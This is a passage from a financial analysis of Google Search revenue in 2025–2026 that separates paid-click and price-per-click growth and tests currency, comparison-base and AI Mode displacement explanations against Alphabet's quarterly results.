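| Q3 2025 | +7% | +7% | +14.5% | +14.5% |
| Q4 2025 | +8% to 13% (estimate) | +3% to 8% (estimate) | | +16.7% |
| Q1 2026 | +13% | +5% | +18.7% | +19.1% |
| Q2 2026 | +13% | +3% | +16.4% | +16.8% |
| Q3 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12.3% | +12% |

The small gaps between the last two columns are no larger than rounding would produce.

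The quarterly estimates are calculated from figures for longer periods. Alphabet's annual report gave changes for all of 2025 (clicks up 6%, price per click up 7%) but not for the fourth quarter. Alphabet (2025) reported increases of 4% and 7% for the first nine months, and the fourth-quarter range comes from subtracting those months from the full year. The range for the second quarter of 2025 comes from subtracting the first and third quarters from the same nine-month figures. Both ranges are based on the assumption that revenue from clicks grew as fast as total Search revenue.

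Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 13% in the first half of the year, so growth slowed by about five percentage points. Rijo's headline compares the 8% with 11% over the first nine months, which understates the slowdown because the nine months include the third quarter.

Rounding matters more for the July slowdown, which was only 2.4 points, but the revenue figures narrow the range. Revenue grew 19.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so if clicks grew by at most 13.5%, the price per click grew by at least 5.0%. By the same reasoning, price growth in the second quarter was between 2.9% and 3.5%. Price growth therefore slowed by 1.5 to 2.6 points, while click growth changed by at most 0.7 points in either direction. Lower price growth accounts for at least 70% of the slowdown, and possibly all of it.

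### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Growth in paid clicks | Growth in cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| The currency tailwind shrinks | No direct change | Slower |
| The year-earlier quarter was stronger | Slower if clicks were strong then | Slower if prices were strong then |
| AI answers satisfy users, or searches move to AI Mode or ChatGPT | Slower | Depends on which clicks disappear |
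| Gemini chooses better ads | Faster | Faster, if advertisers bid more |
| Ads appear on searches that used to have none | Faster | Slower, if the new clicks are cheap |

The size of the price slowdown also fits the currency explanation. Exchange rates raised Alphabet's revenue by 2.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.6% in the second, compared with what it would have been at the previous year's rates. If they affected Search to the same degree, removing them gives:

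first quarter: 1.05 ÷ 1.028 = 1.021

second quarter: 1.03 ÷ 1.006 = 1.024

At constant exchange rates, the price of a click rose about 2% in both quarters. This is better evidence for the currency explanation than the revenue figures alone, because a general slowdown in Search could just as easily have come from slower growth in clicks. The calculation relies on Search having the same exposure to exchange rates as Alphabet as a whole.

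This quarter's data fit the skeptics' explanation less well. If AI answers had begun to take away many more ad clicks in the spring, click growth should have slowed, but it held at about 13%. Paid clicks are a better measure here than revenue per query because dilution doesn't reduce them.

AI Mode could still be displacing ad clicks despite their steady growth, since clicks might have grown 15% without it. Displacement can also show up mainly as a lower average price if the lost clicks are expensive ones. Suppose Google sells 90 clicks at $1 and 10 clicks at $20, for a total of $290 and an average of $2.90. If two of the $20 clicks disappear, clicks fall only 2%, but revenue falls 14% and the average price falls 12%. An analyst looking only at the changes in clicks and average price would probably attribute the revenue decline to lower prices, even if the two clicks were lost because people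 compared mortgages in AI Mode instead.

Something similar could have happened in the second quarter of 2026. But currency effects already explain a slowdown in price growth of about the size observed, so lost mortgage clicks can explain little of it unless something else was pushing prices up at the same time.

### Growth moved from prices to clicks

The larger shift in the source of Search revenue growth, from higher click prices to more clicks, happened before the July results. Alphabet (2025) reported that paid clicks rose 2% and the price per click rose 7% in the first quarter of 2025, so additional clicks accounted for about a quarter of Search revenue growth. By the second quarter of 2026, they accounted for about four-fifths.

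The rise in paid clicks is some of the best evidence for Google's view. People clicked on more ads over this period, even as AI Overviews spread to more searches and AI Mode opened to the public. In July, Pichai said that Google was sending "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features", but he didn't say how many of those clicks were on ads. The paid-click figures are more useful because they count clicks that advertisers paid for. They are hard to reconcile with the skeptics' strongest claim, that AI answers were already making ads on Google unnecessary.

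Alphabet reported faster growth in clicks and slower growth in prices. Adjusted for exchange rates as above, growth in the price per click fell from about 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 6% in the third, and to 2% in early 2026. These figures also don't fit one of the arguments in Google's defense, that AI answers leave fewer clicks but make each one worth more to the advertiser, because that would mean slower growth in clicks and faster growth in prices.

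Google's Schindler said that AI Max and Gemini had put ads on searches that were previously hard to earn money from, which could explain both changes. Clicks on those ads would add to the total and would probably be cheaper than average, since few advertisers had competed for such searches. The average price would then grow more slowly even if no advertiser paid less for the clicks it was already buying.

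Google may have increased ad clicks without any help from AI, by showing more ads on searches that already had some or by placing ads where people are more likely to click. Advertisers with fixed budgets would then pay less for each click, because they would be spreading the same money over more clicks. The filings don't show whether AI or one of these changes raised the number of clicks, so they are better evidence for Google's claim that clicks have increased than for its explanation of why.

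### The third quarter of 2026

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, growth in clicks fell from 13% to 8%, while growth in the price per click rose from 3% to 4%. All of the slowdown in Search revenue growth, from 17% to 12%, therefore came from clicks.

Exchange rates can't directly explain the change in paid clicks. Ashkenazi had forecast that they would begin to reduce revenue slightly in the third quarter, but that would have slowed the growth in click prices. Exchange rates could affect clicks only indirectly, for instance if foreign advertisers changed their budgets.

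Click growth slowed from 13% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. A harder comparison can explain part of the slowdown, because clicks had grown 3% to 5% in the second quarter of 2025 and 7% in the third. Sparks's two-year method, applied to clicks instead of revenue, gives growth of 16% (1.03 × 1.13) to 19% (1.05 × 1.13) over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. If two-year growth had stayed in that range, clicks would have risen 9% to 11% over the year to the third quarter, rather than 8%.

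The comparison accounts for roughly two to four of the five points, leaving one to three unexplained. Rounding could shrink that remainder to almost nothing or add about half a point to it. Displacement would produce a gap like this, but so would Google adding fewer new ad placements than it did a year earlier. This is the first quarter since the start of 2025 in which the click figures at all resemble what the skeptics predicted.

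### Alphabet's explanation

Alphabet does little to explain why paid clicks and cost per click changed. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 attributes changes in paid clicks to "a number of interrelated factors": advertiser spending, changes to its products and policies, and the number of searches, which depends on how many people use Google and how much, "primarily on mobile devices". For cost per click, it lists the mix of devices, countries, products and properties, along with advertiser spending, product and policy changes, and exchange rates. Exchange rates appear only in the list for cost per click, as we would expect if the currency explanation is correct.

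The explanation does not mention AI or give any amounts. It is also standard wording. Alphabet (2025) listed the same factors for the second quarter of 2025 and for the quarter before that, when clicks grew 2%. The wording was the same a year later, when clicks were growing 13%.

### What the averages combine

The percentage changes in paid clicks and click prices cover every country, device and Google property in the Search line. They also combine ordinary results pages with AI Overviews and AI Mode. Growth on Indian phones could therefore offset a large fall in ad clicks on American laptops, and the fall would not be visible in the totals.

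Mixing countries can even make the average price move in the opposite direction from every price in it. In this invented example, each country's price rises 5%:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the United States | 50 at $3.00 | 52 at $3.15 |
| Clicks in India | 50 at $0.20 | 70 at $0.21 |
| Average price per click | $1.60 | $1.46 |

The average price per click falls 9% because a larger share of clicks comes from the country where clicks cost less. Slower growth in Alphabet's cost per click is therefore weak evidence that any particular advertiser is getting a better price.

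Revenue from Google Network, which covers ads on other companies' sites, fell only 1% in the second quarter of 2026 because a 13% rise in the price per impression nearly offset a 12% fall in impressions. That price had risen 6% in the first quarter, so its growth more than doubled even as the boost from exchange rates shrank. Other influences on ad prices can therefore easily outweigh exchange rates, and the close match between currency and click prices in Search could be partly coincidence.

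Alphabet's definition of paid clicks also leaves room for actions other than clicking an ad. The company says that paid clicks "represent engagement by users and include clicks on advertisements". If a user asks a hotel's chat agent a question inside an AI answer but never visits the hotel's website, Alphabet might count that as a paid click, though it hasn't said so.

Alphabet's updates to its counting methods could also distort the figures, and these filings don't give the dates or sizes of those changes. If the company began counting a kind of tap it had previously left out, and this raised the click count by 2%, revenue would stay the same and the average price per click would fall by about 2%. Unless Alphabet also recalculated the previous year, click growth would look about two points faster and price growth about two points slower.

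A change of that size between the first two quarters of 2026 could have made a real slowdown in click growth look like a slowdown in price growth. Without the recount, prices would then have grown about 5% in the second quarter, the same as in the first, even though most of the boost from exchange rates had gone. At constant exchange rates, price growth would have had to jump from about 2% to more than 4% in three months. That is possible, but exchange rates explain the same figures without a recount or a jump in price growth.

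## The October 2026 results as a test of the three views

Year-on-year growth in Search revenue slowed again in the third quarter of 2026, to 12%, after falling from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second. Alphabet reported Search revenue of $63.35 billion on 28 October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Yet Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

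| Line | Q3 2026, $ billion | Growth in Q2 | Growth in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | 63.35 | 17% | 12% |
| YouTube ads | 11.2 | 13% | 9% |
| Google Network | 7.5 | −1% | +1% |
| All Google advertising | 82.0 | 14% | 11% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 82% | 103% |
| All of Alphabet | 127.6 | 24% | 25% |

The advertising total comes from eNCA's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026), an AFP report. The Network figures come from AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*, a summary of the results and the call with analysts. Alphabet's overall growth rose slightly because Cloud revenue doubled, increasing by about $15.5 billion from a year earlier. Search revenue increased by about $6.8 billion over the same period.

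### The market's reaction

In July, Search revenue was within 0.2% of the average forecast. In October, Alphabet's total revenue was about $0.4 billion below FactSet's average forecast of $127.97 billion, Huamani reported. But Cloud revenue was $1.1 billion above the forecast for Cloud, according to TechSpot, so revenue from the rest of Alphabet must have been about $1.5 billion below forecast. If Search accounted for two-thirds of that shortfall, in line with its share of Google Services revenue, it grew nearly two percentage points less than analysts had expected.

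This estimate is rough because the two forecasts may come from different surveys. Still, Ashkenazi told analysts in July to expect a harder comparison and a small drag from exchange rates, and their forecasts presumably allowed for both. Either these effects were larger than analysts thought or something else slowed advertising too.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, to $289.95. They ended Thursday down nearly 13%, a loss of more than $500 billion in market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). In July, most commentators had blamed a higher spending forecast. This time Alphabet left its 2026 forecast unchanged, and EconoTimes cited both disappointing advertising revenue and spending that exceeded the cash coming in.

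Investors also had other bad news to react to. Earnings were $2.12 per share, compared with forecasts of about $3.01. A loss on Alphabet's shareholdings accounted for 55 cents of the gap, which leaves 34 cents. Ashkenazi also repeated that capital expenditure would increase significantly in 2027. The fall in the share price therefore can't show how much investors worried about Search.

David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told Huamani that Alphabet's progress in AI was impressive, but that "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" when the market fears that AI will eat into the business.

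### Google's explanations

Schindler gave analysts four reasons for the slower growth in Search:

- Exchange rates were the largest factor.
- AI Mode queries, which were growing fast, earned less than ordinary searches.
- The European Union had ended its de minimis exemption, which let low-value parcels in without customs duty, and this had hurt some Asian retailers that advertise on Google.
- Media and entertainment companies had gone back to normal spending after an unusually strong second quarter around the World Cup.

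TechSpot reported the reason about AI Mode and noted that Google did not disclose how much less AI Mode earns. AlphaSense's summary gives only the other three reasons. Its list of growth opportunities includes Schindler's statement that most AI Mode queries are incremental. Someone who read only AlphaSense would get a much more favorable picture of AI Mode than someone who read TechSpot.

### How much currency can explain

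Alphabet's total revenue grew 25% in the third quarter, both as reported and in constant currency, so exchange rates had little effect on it. In the second quarter, they had added 0.77 points to growth. Search growth fell 4.8 points between the two quarters, from 16.8% to 12.0%.

Revenue rose 24.7%, from $102.35 billion to $127.58 billion, and the reported constant-currency growth of 25% could have been as high as 25.5% before rounding. Exchange rates could therefore have cost Alphabet up to about $860 million, or 0.8 points of growth. They probably cost it something, since AlphaSense paraphrased Ashkenazi as saying that the headwind would be "somewhat larger" in the fourth quarter, which suggests there was already one in the third.

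The next table shows how much of the slowdown in Search this could explain. The lower figure in the middle column applies if currency had no effect in the third quarter, and the higher one applies if it reduced revenue by $860 million.

| Where the currency effect falls | Slowdown explained, points | Slowdown left, points |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all revenue | 0.8 to 1.6 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| Only on advertising | 1.1 to 2.2 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
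| Only on Search | 1.4 to 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.4 |

Ashkenazi said in both July and October that currency would mainly affect Search and YouTube ads, so the second row is probably closest to the truth. In that case, currency explains between a fifth and a half of the slowdown. Even if the whole effect fell on Search, which is very unlikely, almost two points of the slowdown would remain unexplained.

Schindler could still be right that currency was the largest factor. If his four reasons explain the entire slowdown, the largest must account for at least a quarter of it, or 1.2 points, and currency could have had an effect that large. If currency reduced growth by at most 2.2 points and AI Mode mattered less, as his ranking implies, then AI Mode reduced growth by less than 2.2 points (about $1.2 billion) in the quarter.

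Growth in paid clicks slowed, while growth in click prices did not. This makes the currency explanation less plausible, because exchange rates affect prices. For currency to have mattered much, click prices must have risen faster than before at constant exchange rates, which could happen if, for instance, Google was adding fewer cheap clicks.

### The harder comparison

Search revenue usually rises a little from the second quarter to the third. It rose by about 1.8% in 2024 and 4.4% in 2025, but by only 0.1% in 2026. If it had risen 1.8% in 2026, as it did in 2024, year-over-year growth would have been 13.9%. About 2.9 points of the 4.8-point slowdown therefore come from an unusually strong third quarter in 2025, and 1.9 from a weak one in 2026.

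This is another form of the two-year method used by Daniel Sparks of The Motley Fool. Two-year growth in Search fell from 30.4% in the second quarter to 28.2% in the third. Sparks had told readers to treat anything below 31% as an early warning, and the third-quarter figure was below that threshold.

The strong summer of 2025 accounts for more of the slowdown than currency does, but it also needs explaining. One possible explanation, favorable to Google, is that AI Mode and AI Max both became widely available in 2025 and increased revenue. A lasting gain from them would lift year-over-year growth for only four quarters, so growth would slow in the second half of 2026 even if AI had only helped Search.

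Currency also explains part of the remaining 1.9 points. The adjustment is imprecise because exchange rates affected the 2025 figures too and Alphabet rounds its constant-currency growth. After the adjustment, AI Mode, the customs change and the World Cup together could explain anywhere from zero to about two points. Growth fell short of analysts' forecasts by nearly two points on the rough estimate above, which suggests that these three factors had some effect.

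The fourth quarter has an even harder comparison, because Search grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. Ashkenazi warned that this comparison and the larger currency headwind would weigh on growth. If two-year growth stays at 28.2%, Search will grow about 10% in the fourth quarter, so a figure slightly under 10% would not be a sign that Search had weakened further.

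### Asian retailers and the World Cup

One percentage point of third-quarter growth is worth about $570 million. For the customs change alone to remove a point, Google would have had to earn that much less in three months from the auctions that Asian retailers used to enter. The retailers would have had to cut their spending by even more, because other bidders would have replaced some of it. Google doesn't publish what these retailers spend, but that cut seems large for "some" advertisers in one region reacting to a rule in another.

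Retail was still the largest contributor to Search growth in the third quarter, followed by finance. This doesn't contradict Schindler's explanation, because American shops could have raised their spending by more than Asian exporters to Europe cut theirs.

The World Cup explanation has a problem with timing. The tournament ended on 19 July, so almost half of it, including the final, fell in the third quarter. Spending could have been concentrated in the second quarter only if media companies advertised mostly before the tournament and during its first weeks. That is plausible for a streaming service, which wants people to subscribe before the first match.

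The World Cup's effect on Search was probably small. If it added $250 million to Search revenue in the second quarter and nothing in the third, its end would lower growth by about half a percentage point. If it added half as much in the third quarter, the effect would be about a quarter of a point.

YouTube is a useful comparison because it has no AI Mode but shares most of the other influences on Search. Its ad growth fell by about four points, nearly as much as Search's. Like Search, YouTube was being compared with a strong quarter a year earlier, when its ad revenue grew 15%, and currency affects both in much the same way. Shared causes could therefore account for a large part of the slowdown in Search. However, the World Cup had helped YouTube more than Search, so its end would have slowed YouTube more, and the similarity between the two drops in growth may be partly coincidence.

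### How AI Mode could slow revenue growth

Schindler called performance across Search "robust" in July. In October, he acknowledged that AI Mode earned less per query and gave this as a reason for slower growth. He also said that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental".

These statements are hard to reconcile. Incremental queries can lower revenue per query, but they can't reduce the revenue Google already had. They could slow growth only if they had added more revenue in the previous quarter, which is unlikely for a product whose use was growing so quickly.

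The statements would be compatible if a minority of AI Mode queries replaced ordinary searches. "Majority" would be accurate even if only 51% were incremental and the other 49% used to be ordinary searches. A year earlier, Alphabet had told investors that AI Mode was driving "incremental total query growth". That would be true even if AI Mode had replaced many ordinary searches, as long as it added more queries than it replaced.

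Revenue growth could slow even if few searches moved to AI Mode. Suppose that a search earns half as much after it moves. Growth would then fall by one percentage point if the searches that moved would otherwise have brought in about 2% of Search revenue. If ads appear on only 20% of searches, as in older figures from Google, those could be as few as 0.4% of all searches. Google could therefore be right that AI Mode consists mostly of new questions and still lose a noticeable amount of money on the searches that moved.

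The answer also depends on what Google means by "incremental". Suppose a user made 100 searches last summer and would have made 105 this summer without AI Mode, but instead makes 100 ordinary searches and 15 in AI Mode. All 15 are incremental compared with last year, but only ten are incremental compared with what she would have done without AI Mode, because the other five replaced ordinary searches.

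If an ordinary search earns 6 cents and an AI Mode query earns 1 cent, Google's revenue from her rises from $6.00 to $6.15. Without AI Mode it would have risen to $6.30, so AI Mode halved the growth in revenue, even though her ordinary searches never fell and most of her AI Mode queries were incremental on either definition. A company that looked only for a decline in ordinary searches would miss this effect.

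Schindler may instead have been explaining why revenue had grown more slowly than queries. Pichai had just reported the fastest query growth in five years, and the low revenue from AI Mode queries would explain the gap. On this reading, AI Mode took no revenue from Search, and currency, the comparison and the other reasons must account for the whole slowdown.

Taken literally, Schindler's explanation implies displacement. It was also awkward for him to admit, which makes it more credible than Google's reassurances. But TechSpot mostly paraphrases him, and an executive on a live call may not distinguish between slower revenue growth and a gap between revenue and queries. Displacement seems the more likely reading, but not by much.

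Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", an advertising term for the early part of a purchase, when someone is still finding out what to buy. He presented this as an opportunity to reach customers sooner. Displacement may also happen at this stage, as with the mattress shoppers described earlier. But someone who settles on a mattress in AI Mode may then search for its name on the ordinary page and click on an ad there. Google would count that revenue under ordinary search, which would make AI Mode look less valuable than it is.

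### What the five-year high in queries means

Duane Forrester's contrast between queries and revenue is real, but it doesn't show that revenue per query fell. That would require queries to have grown faster than revenue's 12%, and Google has not said how much they grew. If the five-year high in query growth was 8%, for example, revenue per query still rose by about 4% (1.12 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.04).

If queries grew faster than in the second quarter while revenue growth fell by 4.8 points, growth in revenue per query must have slowed by more than 4%. Exchange rates account for part of that slowdown, because they affect revenue but not the number of queries.

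Google's query count may not measure the same thing it used to. Gadget Hacks, writing about Google's earlier results, pointed out that the company doesn't say whether follow-up questions in an AI Mode conversation count as separate queries. According to AlphaSense, one in five AI Mode searches now uses voice, images or documents, which makes the count even harder to compare with that of five years ago.

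### More ads in AI Mode

Google responded to the concern about AI Mode by promising more ads. Executives said that its experiments had been encouraging and that it had begun extending ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode to more users and more kinds of query, including in countries outside the United States. For American users, it was also extending ads to conversations with several rounds of questions.

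This could narrow the gap considerably, because AI Mode's earnings are low partly because it showed no ads at all in some places. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of AI Mode queries come from the United States and earn half as much as ordinary searches, while the rest earn nothing. AI Mode queries then earn, on average, 17% as much as ordinary searches. If Google extends ads to countries with another third of the queries, and those queries also earn half as much as ordinary searches, the average doubles to 33% without any improvement in the ads themselves.

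In the example, even ads in every country would bring AI Mode only to 50%. To go further, Google would have to show more ads per answer or earn more from each ad. Google called its experiments "promising" but published no results from them. The extension abroad began around the end of October, too late to affect the third quarter, and will help for only about two months of the fourth.

According to Forrester's summary of his argument, every reason Google gave for the slowdown is temporary except one. The exception is presumably AI Mode. He is right that the other reasons should fade. The World Cup is over, and a change in exchange rates or customs rules stops affecting year-over-year growth after a year, even if the lost revenue never returns.

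AI Mode is different because its use keeps growing, so any displacement can take a little more from growth each quarter. But the loss also depends on the gap in earnings, which Google is trying to close by improving its ads. If AI Mode's use doubles while the gap halves, the loss from displaced searches stays the same and doesn't slow growth any further. Forrester's distinction therefore holds only while AI Mode's use grows faster than the gap narrows.

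### The second quarter in light of October

Schindler was explaining the change from the second quarter to the third. He did not say that AI Mode had slowed growth in the second quarter. But it presumably earned less than ordinary search then too, because it showed few ads, and only in the United States.

AI Mode's growth rate gives a rough idea of how much it could have slowed revenue growth in the second quarter. In May, Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode queries were still more than doubling every quarter. If displacement also doubled each quarter, it would have added half as much loss in the second quarter as in the third. AI Mode could then have taken at most about 1.1 points off second-quarter growth, assuming the largest possible currency effect. A more moderate loss of one point in the third quarter would imply half a point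 in the second. The constant-currency estimates can't rule out a loss that small, and it would be easy to miss in the rounded paid-click figures.

The World Cup probably helped Search in the second quarter, as well as YouTube. In July, Schindler had included media and entertainment among the industries behind Search growth, but Ashkenazi had said that the tournament mainly helped YouTube. In October, Schindler mentioned the World Cup when explaining Search's results and called media spending in the second quarter unusually strong. Without the tournament, Search growth in that quarter would probably have been a little lower than 17%. This makes it more likely that there was a small real slowdown, which the currency figures could not rule out.

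If currency mainly affects advertising, Search grew by 15.7% in constant currency in the second quarter and by 12.0% to 13.2% in the third. Growth had stayed close to 16% from the end of 2025 until June 2026, so most of the underlying slowdown came after June.
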